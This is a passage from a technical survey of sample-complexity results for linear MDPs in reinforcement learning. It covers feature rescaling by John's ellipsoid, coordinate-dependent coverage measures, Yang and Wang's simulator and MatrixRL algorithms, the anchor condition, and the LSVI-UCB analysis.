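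*Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2022) uses a stronger condition. It replaces each signed measure by its total variation, which counts negative mass as positive, and requires the resulting vector |μ|(𝒮) to have length at most √d. This implies Krishnamurthy's condition, because no coordinate of ∫f dμ can exceed the total variation of that coordinate. The converse fails even in the running example. With features (1, x)/√2, |μ|(𝒮) is (√2, √2), which has length 2 and so exceeds the limit of √2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the simplex features ((1+x)/2, (1−x)/2), and the length falls to √2. Rotation preserves the lengths of the features and the angles between them, so the stronger condition depends on a choice of axes that makes no difference to ridge regression. Krishnamurthy's condition limits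 the total variation of each coordinate to √d, so it limits the length of |μ|(𝒮) to d. The two conditions therefore differ by at most a factor of √d.

Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*, drop the measures. In the exact case of their definition, every function f from states to [0, H] must have a parameter vector of length at most L₂ whose inner product with φ gives the expected value of f at the next state. They describe this as a generalisation compatible with all existing algorithms for linear MDPs. The features may have length up to L₁, and they aim for an algorithm whose number of interactions depends on L₁ and L₂ only through their logarithms.

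Such a weak dependence is plausible because a learner that knows a limit L on the weights can choose λ = 1/L². The penalty then causes an error of at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). A smaller λ makes the covering number larger, but only through a logarithm. The same is true of the sum of uncertainties if the proof caps each term, as it can because no value exceeds H. In the example with ε = 0.01, λ = 1/5,000 brings the prediction at x = 1 back to 0.998. However, the usual assumption permits any ε, so it doesn't provide a value of L.

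### Why the corrected bound costs nothing

Choosing better coordinates solves the problem without a new assumption. In *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*, Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2021) point out that Jin and colleagues do not justify the words "without loss of generality", and they supply a proof, using a lemma that they apply to μ(𝒮) and θ. Elsewhere in the paper they too bound an integral by the length of μ(𝒮), but their lemma is general enough to give the stronger condition directly.

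Suppose the feature vectors are bounded and span all d dimensions. The smallest-volume ellipsoid containing these vectors and their negatives is centred at the origin, because the set is symmetric about the origin. It therefore has the form {u : uᵀBu ≤ 1} for some positive definite matrix B. Let A = B^{1/2} and define new features φ′ = Aφ. In these coordinates the smallest enclosing ellipsoid is the unit ball, so ‖φ′‖ ≤ 1. Replacing each coefficient vector z with z′ = A⁻¹z leaves every inner product φᵀz unchanged.

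It remains to show that z′ is short. A theorem of Fritz John describes how a set touches its smallest enclosing ellipsoid. *Randomized Rounding for the Largest Simplex Problem* (2014) derives the version for ellipsoids centred at the origin from convex duality. When the ellipsoid is the unit ball, there are points u₁, …, uₘ of the set on its surface and non-negative weights cᵢ with

Σ cᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ = I.

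(If the set is infinite, some uᵢ may be limits of feature vectors, which makes no difference below.) Each uᵢ has length 1, so taking the trace of both sides gives Σ cᵢ = d. Now suppose that |φᵀz| ≤ F for every pair. Then

‖z′‖² = Σ cᵢ(uᵢᵀz′)² ≤ Σ cᵢF² = dF²,

and hence ‖z′‖ ≤ √d F. A linear function whose values are at most F on all the features has a weight vector of length at most √d F.

Krishnamurthy's condition follows from the lemma with z = ∫f dμ, where |f| ≤ 1. The inner product φᵀz is the expected value of f at the next state, so it lies between −1 and 1, and F = 1. The matrix A depends only on the features, so the same rescaling works for every f and every step. With z = θ, the lemma gives ‖θ′‖ ≤ √d because rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the weights of a policy's action values, F = H, so the bound is H√d. This is half the bound that Jin and colleagues claimed, and the argument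 does not involve μ.

In the running example, the features (1, εx)/√2 and their negatives form two opposite sides of a rectangle. The smallest ellipse containing it has semi-axes 1 and ε, so the matrix A stretches the second coordinate by a factor of 1/ε. This restores φ = (1, x)/√2 and turns the ellipse into the unit circle. The features at x = 1 and x = −1 lie on this circle, and with weights c₁ = c₂ = 1, their matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ sum to the identity. The squared length of any weight vector is therefore the sum of its squared predictions at these two points. For the probability of reaching a, the predictions are 1 and 0, so the weight vector's length falls from 70.7 to 1.

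### What the rescaling requires

The learner must know φ to compute A, but it needs no data, because A does not depend on the rewards or transitions. Wei and colleagues compare the rescaling to feature normalisation, a standard first step in machine learning. Applying a single matrix to all the feature vectors keeps the MDP linear, unlike dividing each vector by its own length.

The features also have to be bounded, since no ellipsoid encloses an unbounded set. If they span fewer than d dimensions, the learner can first remove the redundant coordinates, which reduces d to the number that remain. A learner that is still choosing its features has a harder task, because the ellipsoid changes with them. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* also calls the condition on every f restrictive in practice, because checking it requires integrating an arbitrary function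 against μ.

Rescaling the features requires no extra samples and loses no generality, but computing the ellipsoid can be slow. For a finite list of vectors vᵢ, the task is a convex problem of finding the positive definite matrix W with the largest determinant such that vᵢᵀWvᵢ ≤ 1 for all i. *Volumetric Spanners* (2013) gives a running time of order n^3.5 for n points, times a logarithm of the accuracy, and reports that no efficient algorithm is known for general convex sets. With a million states and ten actions, n is 10⁷ and n^3.5 is about 3 × 10²⁴.

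An approximation is enough, and experimental design provides one. Suppose a set of pairs with probabilities pᵢ has the average matrix G = Σ pᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ, and φᵀG⁻¹φ ≤ 2d for every pair. Rescaling by A = (2dG)^{−1/2} gives features of length at most 1. It also gives

‖A⁻¹z‖² = 2d Σ pᵢ(φᵢᵀz)² ≤ 2dF²,

so the limit on the weights is only √2 times larger than with the exact ellipsoid. The best possible design achieves d in place of 2d, and in John's theorem the probabilities cᵢ/d are such a design. The pairs a learner with a simulator should query are thus the ones that fix the right scale for the features.

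### Coverage numbers depend on the coordinates

The choice of coordinates also affects measures of dataset quality. Let Σ now denote the average of φφᵀ over the data. Full coverage usually means a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and sample requirements often grow as this eigenvalue shrinks. Suppose the data contain x = 1 and x = −1 equally often. With the features (1, εx)/√2, Σ is diagonal with entries 1/2 and ε²/2. At ε = 1 the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5, the largest it can be when d = 2 and ‖φ‖ ≤ 1. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.00005, although the data are the same.

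The quantity φᵀΣ⁻¹φ does not have this defect. It stays the same if the features change to Mφ, because Σ changes to MΣMᵀ and the matrices cancel. In the example, it equals 1 + x², which is 2 at both observed values of x for every ε.

| Quantity | ε = 1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue of Σ | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| φᵀΣ⁻¹φ at x = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the weights for the probability of reaching a | 1 | 70.7 |
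| Prediction at x = 1 from 1,000 observations, λ = 1 (true value 1) | 0.998 | 0.52 |
| Effective observations 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) at x = 1, same data | 501 | 956 |

The last row shows that the regularised matrix Λ also has the problem, because the added term λI stays the same when the features change. With ε = 0.01 the learner's prediction is much worse, yet its apparent number of observations nearly doubles. The penalty relies on the weights being short, so the learner treats the second coordinate as almost known when it has barely begun to estimate it. The exploration bonus therefore shrinks, and for small enough ε it no longer covers the error.

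Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, make a similar objection for the problem of estimating one policy's value from data that another policy collected. Some error bounds for this problem involve the inverse of a matrix's smallest singular value, and multiplying all features by a constant changes that value arbitrarily. They explain that recovering the weight vector requires a sufficiently large smallest eigenvalue, but predicting the policy's value requires accuracy only in the direction of its average feature vector φ, which φᵀΣ⁻¹φ measures. The convention ‖φ‖ ≤ 1 does not remove the problem with the smallest singular value, because it limits the overall length of the features but not how small one coordinate may be.

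After the rescaling of Wei and colleagues, the two measures are closely related. Let C be the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over all pairs. Because the features have length at most 1, C is at most the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue. In the other direction, John's identity gives

trace(Σ⁻¹) = Σ cᵢuᵢᵀΣ⁻¹uᵢ ≤ dC,

where the middle expression is a sum over the contact points, and the trace is at least the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue. That inverse therefore lies between C and dC. Without the rescaling there is no such upper limit: at ε = 0.01 it is 20,000, while C is 2.

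Wagenmaker and Jamieson assume that at every step some policy produces a positive smallest eigenvalue. Whether it is positive does not depend on the coordinates, but its size does. The leading term of their sample requirement uses a form like φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, which does not depend on the coordinates, and neither do the horizon H and the number of independent features d. Limits on the length of θ, w or ∫f dμ do depend on them, as do the total variation of μ, the effect of any fixed λ, and the regularity constants in Yang and Wang's exploration results. Changing the coordinates can make a sample bound that contains the inverse of a smallest eigenvalue thousands of times larger for the same data, so two such bounds can be compared meaningfully only if both use the same coordinates.

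## The Yang and Wang results: learning with a simulator and by exploration

In 2019, Yang and Wang published two papers that bound how much data a learner needs when transitions are linear in known features. One covers learning with a simulator, and the other covers online learning in episodes, where the learner also knows features of the next state. Both assume that the learner knows the rewards and has to learn only the transitions.

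### Extrapolating from d state-action pairs

A learner with a simulator can pick d pairs whose feature vectors are linearly independent, which Yang and Wang call a representative set. Every other feature vector is then a combination of theirs, φ(s, a) = Σₖ λₖ φ(sₖ, aₖ). The weights λₖ depend on (s, a), and the learner can compute them because it knows φ. Since transitions are linear in φ, the same weights apply to them:

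P(· | s, a) = Σₖ λₖ P(· | sₖ, aₖ).

Estimates of the average next value at d pairs therefore yield an estimate at every pair. But the extrapolation can magnify errors. If each of the d estimates is off by at most e, their weighted combination can be off by as much as e Σₖ|λₖ|. Yang and Wang assume that Σₖ|λₖ| is at most a constant L for every pair. The weights λₖ add up to 1 because each pair's transition probabilities do, so L is at least 1.

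In the running example, with features (1, x)/√2, the pairs at x = −1 and x = 1 give weights (1−x)/2 and (1+x)/2, so L = 1. The pairs at x = 0 and x = ½ give weights 1−2x and 2x, which are 3 and −2 at x = −1, so L = 5. Unlike the smallest eigenvalue of the previous section, L does not depend on the coordinates, because replacing φ by Mφ leaves the weights unchanged. For any finite set of features, the learner can keep L to at most d by picking the d pairs whose feature matrix has the largest determinant in absolute value, because Cramer's rule then shows that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value.

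### Phased parametric Q-learning

The basic algorithm stores one vector w of d numbers, an estimate of the integral ∫V dμ, and computes values from it when it needs them:

Q_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + γφ(s, a)ᵀw, V_w(s) = maxₐ Q_w(s, a).

It starts from w = 0 and runs about 1/(1−γ) rounds, up to a logarithm. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw m new next states from each of the d representative pairs.
2. Average V_w over the next states of each pair, after clipping V_w to the range from 0 to 1/(1−γ).
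3. Solve a d × d linear system for the new w, so that φᵀw equals the observed average at each representative pair.

Each round is a noisy step of value iteration. The algorithm draws new samples after fixing V_w, so a standard concentration inequality applies without the covering number that Jin and colleagues need for their online algorithm.

The sample count follows from tracking the error. An average of m values, each at most 1/(1−γ), is off by about 1/((1−γ)√m). Extrapolation multiplies this by L, and accumulation over rounds by 1/(1−γ). Acting greedily on inaccurate action values can cost another factor of 1/(1−γ), since the agent may make a slightly wrong choice at every step. The final policy therefore loses about L/((1−γ)³√m). Setting this equal to ε gives m = L²/((1−γ)⁶ε²), and with d pairs and 1/(1−γ) rounds the total is

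dL²/((1−γ)⁷ε²).

For d = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and L = 1, this is 10¹⁰ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent 7 is the same as for the tabular algorithm the method builds on. The theorem also covers transitions that are only approximately linear, with an extra error term.

### The anchor condition

To do better, Yang and Wang assume that every feature vector is a convex combination of the feature vectors of anchor pairs, so the weights λₖ are non-negative as well as adding up to 1. With d anchors, this is the case L = 1. After a change of coordinates, each anchor's feature vector is a unit vector and every other pair's is a vector of probabilities. The process is then a mixture of d hidden modes, as in soft state aggregation, but each mode must also occur unmixed at some pair.

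Anchors have to be the corners of the feature set. Wang, Yan and Fan (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model*, state instead that simplex features satisfy the condition with any d linearly independent pairs as anchors. The running example, which has simplex features after a rotation, is a counterexample. The pairs at x = 0 and x = ½ are linearly independent, but with these as anchors the pair at x = −1 has weights 3 and −2, so the condition fails.

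Yang and Wang remark that a learner can always satisfy the condition by using more anchors. If the feature set has more than d corners, the learner makes each corner an anchor and replaces φ(s, a) with its vector of convex weights on the anchors. The transitions remain linear in the new features, and the learner can find the anchors in advance because it knows φ. The sample count then depends on the number of anchors instead of d.

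How much this raises the dimension varies widely. The earlier process with four pairs, in which P₄ = P₂ + P₃ − P₁, has d = 3 and four corners, so the dimension rises from 3 to 4. But Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, point out that the number of corners may be much larger than d. With the ten features (1, x₁, …, x₉)/√10, where each xᵢ is 1 or −1, there are 2⁹ = 512 corners.

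Features on a circle are worse still. Let φ = (1, cos α, sin α)/√2, and let the process move to one of four states with probabilities (1 ± cos α)/4 and (1 ± sin α)/4. If all state-action pairs have different angles, each pair's feature vector is a corner of their convex hull, so every pair has to be an anchor and the sample count is again that of the tabular case. The basic algorithm avoids this problem because three equally spaced pairs give L = 5/3.

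### Reaching the optimal count

With d anchors, Yang and Wang's improved algorithm needs d/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, for ε below 1. In the example above, this is 10⁶ samples instead of 10¹⁰. The ratio is (1−γ)⁻⁴, or 10⁸ when γ = 0.99.

Part of the gain comes from keeping the value estimate V below the value of the current policy π. The algorithm maintains the inequality

V(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γE[V(s′)] for every state s.

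Applying the right-hand side repeatedly can then only raise V, and the iterates converge to V^π, so V ≤ V^π ≤ V⋆. If V is within ε of V⋆, so is V^π, and the learner avoids the factor of 1/(1−γ) that the basic algorithm incurs when it turns values into actions.

To maintain the inequality, the algorithm subtracts a confidence width from the estimated average at each anchor, so that with high probability every estimate is too low. Because the weights are non-negative, the predictions at all other pairs are then too low as well. In the process with four pairs, the prediction at pair 4 gives pair 1 a negative weight, so an estimate at pair 1 that is too low by 0.2 raises that prediction by 0.2. The algorithm also keeps all its earlier weight vectors, about 1/(1−γ) of them up to logarithmic factors, and uses the largest value that any of them gives, so V never falls from one round to the next.

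Variance reduction saves samples by splitting each estimate into two parts. At the start of a phase, the algorithm fixes a reference function V₀ and estimates its average next value at every anchor from about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. In each later round, it estimates only the average of V − V₀, which takes about 1/(1−γ)² new samples per anchor because V stays close to V₀. In the example, the reference estimate takes 10⁵ samples per anchor, whereas ten rounds of corrections take 1,000 in total. Each phase halves the largest possible error, which starts at 10, so seven phases bring it below 0.1.

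The remaining error comes from the reference estimate. At anchor k it is about σₖ/√m, where σₖ is the standard deviation of V⋆ at the next state and m is the number of reference samples. At another pair, the error is at most Σₖ λₖσₖ/√m. Yang and Wang show that Σₖ λₖσₖ is no larger than the standard deviation at that pair, because the variance of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its components' variances. In the running example, the next state is certain at x = ±1, so both anchors have zero variance, while the pair at x = 0 has the most. The inequality fails if the representative pairs are x = 0 and x = ½, because the learner must then extrapolate from two noisy pairs to a pair with no noise.

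The discounted standard deviations along a trajectory sum to at most order (1−γ)^{−3/2}, by the same total-variance argument as in the tabular case. With m samples per anchor, the policy's loss is therefore about (1−γ)^{−3/2}/√m, so m = 1/((1−γ)³ε²) suffices for a loss of about ε.

### The matching lower bound

Yang and Wang prove that, for small ε, any algorithm with fewer than order d/((1−γ)³ε² log(1/ε)) samples fails with probability at least 1/3 on some MDP with d features. The proof embeds a hard tabular MDP with d − 1 state-action pairs in a larger MDP and gives each of these pairs its own unit vector as its feature vector. All the other pairs share the last unit vector and lead to a state where the agent stays forever and receives no reward. An algorithm that solves the larger MDP therefore also solves the small one. Since the features are unit vectors, the anchor condition holds,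 so the bound applies even to algorithms that rely on that condition.

This proof uses a tabular bound from a 2018 paper by Sidford and colleagues, who derived it from the 2013 bound of Azar and colleagues. The gaps Zurek and Chen found in the older proof hardly affect this result, because Yang and Wang's reduction works with any tabular lower bound, including the separate 2020 bound.

### Simpler algorithms with the same anchors

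Later work achieved the optimal sample count with a simpler algorithm. Cui and Yang (2020), in *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?*, draw all samples at the start, estimate the next-state distribution at each anchor from observed frequencies, and extend the estimates to other state-action pairs with the weights λₖ. They then solve the estimated MDP with any planning algorithm. Again d/((1−γ)³ε²) samples suffice, now for ε up to (1−γ)^{−1/2}, which is 10 when γ = 0.99.

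Only the average next value has to be accurate, so the estimated transition probabilities may be far from the true ones. The error in this average is hard to bound because the planner's value function depends on the same samples. Cui and Yang observe that one anchor's samples affect a policy's values only through a single number. After replacing that anchor's estimated distribution with the true one, they can restore the same values by adding uλₖ(s, a) to the reward for a suitable number u. The value functions for a fine grid of u then approximate every value function that could arise, and none of them depends on that anchor's samples.

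Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for planning in an estimated model. They also showed that ordinary Q-learning, which updates its estimates without building a model, needs d/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples to estimate Q⋆ within ε, and that the exponent 4 cannot be lowered for this algorithm. For a finite horizon, *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces Cui and Yang's sample count from dH⁴/ε² to dH³/ε² when transitions are the same at every step.

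Designers can often choose features that satisfy the anchor condition. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives inventory and storage control as examples, where practitioners choose a grid of states and use piecewise-linear features with breakpoints on the grid. With adjacent breakpoints at stock levels of 10 and 20, the features at level 14 are 0.6 times those at 10 plus 0.4 times those at 20, so the breakpoints are anchors. The requirement that transitions be linear in these features is harder to meet.

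### Without anchors, the count grows to d²

If some weights are negative, the plug-in method can produce negative probabilities. In the process with four pairs, pairs 1 and 2 each lead to s₁ half the time, and pairs 3 and 4 never do. The estimated probability of moving from pair 4 to s₁ is therefore the observed frequency at pair 2 minus that at pair 1. This difference has mean zero, so it is negative almost half the time, however many samples the learner draws. Cui and Yang prove that such a case exists whenever L exceeds 1. When estimated probabilities are negative, the estimated model may have no optimal policy, and different planners may return very different policies. Value iteration still works, with dL²/ε² samples times a power of 1/(1−γ) that they don't specify.

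Lattimore and colleagues avoid anchors and the constant L by sampling more than d pairs. They choose the pairs with a near-optimal experimental design, which needs at most 4d log log d + 16 of them, and fit a linear function by weighted least squares. For any feature map, the error at an unsampled pair is then at most √(2d) times the largest error at a sampled one. Their algorithm simulates the current policy from each pair in the design, fits the policy's action values and moves to the greedy policy. This requires the action values of every policy to be linear, which is a weaker condition than linear transitions.

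Their abstract gives a count of d/((1−γ)⁴ε²), but the policy's loss can be √d/(1−γ)² times the ε in that formula. When ε denotes the policy's loss, as in the other results here, the count becomes d²/((1−γ)⁸ε²). In *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs*, Weisz, György and colleagues (2022) change the policy in a state only when the estimates show with confidence that the change improves it. This reduces the loss by a factor of 1/(1−γ) and the count to d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²). Their simulator also only has to restart from states the learner has already seen.

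Weisz and colleagues prove that some exactly linear MDPs require on the order of d²/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, even with unrestricted access to the simulator. So no algorithm can achieve Yang and Wang's rate for every feature map, although the rate is optimal for features with d anchors.

The features with 512 corners show where the extra factor comes from. Suppose a learner spreads n noisy observations evenly over the corners and fits d weights. At a typical corner, the errors in the weights partly cancel, leaving an error of about √(d/n). At the corner whose signs all match those of the errors, the errors add up to about d/√n, and a learner that picks the highest estimate tends to choose such corners. Keeping this error below ε takes d²/ε² observations. With d anchors, the error at any pair is an average of the errors at the anchors, so it cannot exceed the largest anchor error. *Optimal Uniform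 OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* likewise suggests that the linear dependence on d reflects the strength of the anchor condition.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs*, match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for ε ≤ 1−γ. Ordinary least squares on a design bounds the error at every pair in terms of the largest error at any sampled pair, so the bound is no tighter at pairs with much less noise. Kitamura and colleagues instead divide each observation and its features by an estimate of the standard deviation of the next value. The error at each pair is then proportional to the standard deviation of the next value there, and the total-variance argument works without anchors.

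The algorithm has to estimate the weights from data. It first runs without weights to get a rough value function, then estimates the variance of the next value, and then runs again with weights. The guarantee for the variance step is false as stated, because the method fits the variance, which need not be linear in φ, as a linear function of φ. In the running example, suppose that a has value 1/(1−γ) = 100 and b has value 0. The optimal design uses x = −1 and x = 1, where the variance is zero, so the fit predicts zero everywhere. At x = 0 the standard deviation is 50, but the guarantee implies that it is at most 10. Fitting the averages of V and V² separately, both of which are linear in φ, and computing the variance from them fixes the step with the same order of samples.

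Kitamura and colleagues tested the method on 300 random linear MDPs modelled on the hard case of Weisz and colleagues. Weighting by the true standard deviation brought the loss close to zero with 100 samples per state-action pair in each round. With estimated weights, the method beat unweighted regression when it used 100,000 samples to estimate the variance, but 5,000 were too few to match the true weights.

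The table compares the counts needed to find an ε-optimal policy, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses d = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

| Method | Condition on the features | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased parametric Q-learning | d pairs with constant L | dL²/((1−γ)⁷ε²) | 10¹⁰ if L = 1 |
| Improved version, or planning in an estimated model | d anchors | d/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10⁶ |
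| The same with 512 anchors | 512 corners | 512/((1−γ)³ε²) | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Policy iteration on a design | none | d²/((1−γ)⁸ε²) | 10¹² |
| Confident policy iteration | none | d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) | 10¹⁰ |
| Variance-weighted regression | none | d²/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10⁷ |

Variance-weighted regression needs fewer samples than 512 anchors would, but its theorem assumes that the learner can compute an optimal design for any weights, which may require checking the features of every state-action pair. Research on simulators has since moved to other objectives. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies problems in which the policy must also satisfy a constraint. Earlier work on linear MDPs had analysed such problems only for online regret.

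### Exploration when the next-state features are known

For online learning, Yang and Wang use their stronger model P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀM⋆ψ(s′), where the d′-dimensional features ψ are known and the matrix M⋆ is unknown but the same at every step.

Their algorithm, MatrixRL, estimates M⋆ by ridge regression. Let G be the sum of ψ(s′)ψ(s′)ᵀ over all states. Then

E[ψ(s′)ᵀG⁻¹ | s, a] = φ(s, a)ᵀM⋆ Σ ψ(s′)ψ(s′)ᵀG⁻¹ = φ(s, a)ᵀM⋆,

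so the learner can regress the vectors ψ(s′)ᵀG⁻¹ on φ. The estimate is M̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φψᵀG⁻¹, where the sum runs over the observed transitions and Λ has λ = 1. In the running example with ψ(a) = (1, 0) and ψ(b) = (0, 1), G is the identity, and the columns of M̂ estimate μ(a) and μ(b).

Before each episode, the learner forms a confidence ball of matrices M that satisfy

‖Λ^{1/2}(M − M̂)‖ ≤ √β,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries and β is of order d, up to logarithms. With high probability the ball contains M⋆. The factor Λ^{1/2} makes the ball narrow in directions the learner has explored and wide in the others. Working backwards from the last step, the learner computes

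Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + max φ(s, a)ᵀMu, with u = Σ ψ(s′)Vₕ₊₁(s′),

where the maximum is over the ball and Vₕ₊₁ is clipped to the range from 0 to H. These values are never below the optimal ones if the ball contains M⋆. The maximum exceeds the plain estimate φᵀM̂u by at most √β‖u‖√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), so the learner can add an exploration bonus of this form and skip the maximisation.

### What the regularity constants hide

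Yang and Wang state their regret bounds in terms of constants that limit the size of the features and of M⋆:

- The squared entries of M⋆ add up to at most C_M d.
- Every φ(s, a) has squared length at most C_φ d.
- Every vector ψ(s′)ᵀG⁻¹ has length at most C′_ψ.
- For every function V of the next state with |V| ≤ 1, the vector Σ ψ(s′)V(s′) has size at most C_ψ.

The regret bound depends on how the last condition measures size. If C_ψ limits the Euclidean length, the regret over T = KH steps is of order H²d√T, up to logarithmic factors. If it limits only the largest coordinate, the algorithm uses a different ball and the stated bound is H²d^{3/2}√T. The lemmas in the proof give H^{3/2} in place of H².

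The d^{3/2} bound needs a correction. When only the largest coordinate of u is bounded, the proof must bound the sum of the absolute entries of φᵀ(M − M̂). This vector has d′ entries, so the sum can be as large as √d′ times the vector's Euclidean length, but Yang and Wang use √d. The proof therefore supports a bound of H²d√(d′T), which agrees with the stated one if d′ is about d.

The difference matters for one of their examples, in which ψ has one coordinate per state. Knowing ψ then adds nothing to the linear MDP assumption, and d′ = S, so the corrected bound grows with √S. Under the Euclidean condition, C_ψ equals √S. Either way, a regret bound that does not depend on the number of states requires informative features ψ.

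Yang and Wang call the rate d√T nearly optimal because it matches the lower bound for linear bandits, the case H = 1. A one-step problem with known rewards leaves nothing to learn, so the comparison applies to their extension to unknown linear rewards, which adds regret of order d√T. They also give a version for kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two pairs and can represent infinitely many features. This version replaces d with an effective dimension computed from the determinant of the matrix of similarities.

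### The case for dropping ψ

Knowing ψ reduces the number of unknowns from 10⁷ to 100 when there are a million states and d = d′ = 10. The regression targets then depend only on the observed next states, and the same estimate of M⋆ can be used for every step and value function. The proof therefore needs no covering number, and the bonus multiplier is of order H√d under the Euclidean condition.

In return, the learner has to know how next states resemble each other. Both G and u are sums over all states, which Yang and Wang suggest approximating by random sampling. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) still uses a model of this type, with bilinear transitions, for objectives more general than a sum of rewards.

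Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB, does not use ψ. It regresses the estimated values of the observed next states directly on φ, without a sum over all states. Without ψ, their proof needs a covering number, which raises the multiplier of the bonus from order H√d to order Hd. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses the same kind of regression as LSVI-UCB for long-run average rewards.

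## Online learning without a coverage assumption

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB), starts with no data, no simulator and no information about the MDP beyond φ. Its regret bound holds in every linear MDP, even when some feature directions are hard or impossible to reach. The algorithm needs no coverage assumption because it assigns high estimated values where it has little data. The learner then either goes there and collects data, or has enough evidence that other actions are at least as good.

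### One episode of LSVI-UCB

Before episode k, the learner sets V̂ to zero after the last step and works backwards from step H to step 1. At step h it computes

Λₕ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ,

ŵₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ Σ φᵢ [rᵢ + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′ᵢ)],

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = min{φ(s, a)ᵀŵₕ + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s, a)), H},

V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q̂ₕ(s, a).

The sums run over the k − 1 earlier episodes, and φᵢ, rᵢ and s′ᵢ are the features, reward and next state at step h of episode i. The learner then plays episode k, taking the action with the largest Q̂ₕ in each state and never exploring at random.

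The second line is ridge regression. Its targets depend on V̂ₕ₊₁, which changes from one episode to the next, so the learner has to re-evaluate V̂ₕ₊₁ at every next state it has seen. The third line adds the exploration bonus, which equals β/√m when the data contain m effective observations in the direction φ(s, a). Jin and colleagues set λ = 1 and β of order dH, up to logarithmic factors. The cap at H is harmless because no true value exceeds H. But the bonus alone is at least H until m reaches about d², so early estimates have little influence on the learner's actions.

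In the running example, with features (1, x)/√2, the uncertainty φᵀΛ⁻¹φ starts at 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. After one visit to x = 1, it falls to ½ at x = 1 but stays at 1 at x = −1, because the two feature vectors are perpendicular. The bonus, before the cap is applied, therefore falls by 29% at x = 1 and does not change at x = −1.

### Linear targets

The proof begins by identifying what the regression estimates. Let

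w̄ₕ = θₕ + ∫V̂ₕ₊₁ dμₕ.

Because transitions are linear, ⟨φ(s, a), w̄ₕ⟩ equals rₕ(s, a) + E[V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)] for every state-action pair, so the regression is realisable with w̄ₕ as its correct answer. The later steps of the proof use linear transitions only through this identity.

Linear Bellman completeness, a weaker condition that Jamieson considers in *Linear MDPs and Online RL*, may not be enough. It requires the Bellman optimality update of a linear function to be linear, so it covers next-state values of the form maxₐ φ(s, a)ᵀw. But V̂ also contains the bonus, which is not linear in φ, so completeness does not guarantee that the average of V̂ over next states is linear.

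Jin and colleagues note that their proof needs linear averages only for the functions V̂ that the algorithm can produce, which may be a weaker requirement for special feature maps. For general feature maps and policies, the assumption can hardly be weakened. Suppose there are finitely many states, each with two actions whose features differ. If the Bellman update for every policy maps linear functions to linear functions, then the transitions must be linear in φ. To prove this, Jin and colleagues pick a state x₀ and a linear function whose values at two actions in x₀ differ by 1. They then compare two policies that choose these two actions in x₀ and agree everywhere else. The two updates of the function differ by P(x₀ | s, a), which is therefore linear, as the difference of two linear functions. Under these conditions, the definition of a linear MDP in *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning*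 therefore implies linear transitions.

### Learning averages instead of probabilities

The regression implicitly estimates the next-state distribution at (s, a) by placing weight φ(s, a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φᵢ on each observed next state s′ᵢ. With infinitely many states, this estimate may never become accurate in total variation. But the algorithm uses it only to average V̂, and those averages become accurate.

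For a function V fixed in advance, the noise in each target is V(s′ᵢ) − E[V(s′)]. This noise has mean zero given everything that happened before, even though the learner chose φᵢ based on earlier results. A concentration inequality for such sequences bounds the regression error at every state-action pair by about H√d times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), up to logarithmic factors.

V̂ₕ₊₁ depends on the observed data, so it could be too high at exactly the states the learner has seen. The observed averages would then be too high as well, and more averaging would not reveal the error. The finite cover described earlier controls this error, but the logarithm of the cover's size appears alongside d in the squared error. Because the bonus contains a d × d matrix, that logarithm is of order d², so β has to be of order Hd. Without the bonus, each function would have only d parameters and β would be of order H√d. The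 bonus therefore adds a factor of √d to the regret bound.

### Optimism and the sum of the bonuses

With high probability, every regression error is now smaller than the bonus at the same pair. It follows that Q̂ₕ ≥ Qₕ⋆ everywhere, by induction from the last step. If V̂ₕ₊₁ ≥ Vₕ₊₁⋆, then before the cap

Q̂ₕ(s, a) ≥ ⟨φ(s, a), w̄ₕ⟩ = rₕ(s, a) + E[V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)] ≥ rₕ(s, a) + E[Vₕ₊₁⋆(s′)] = Qₕ⋆(s, a).

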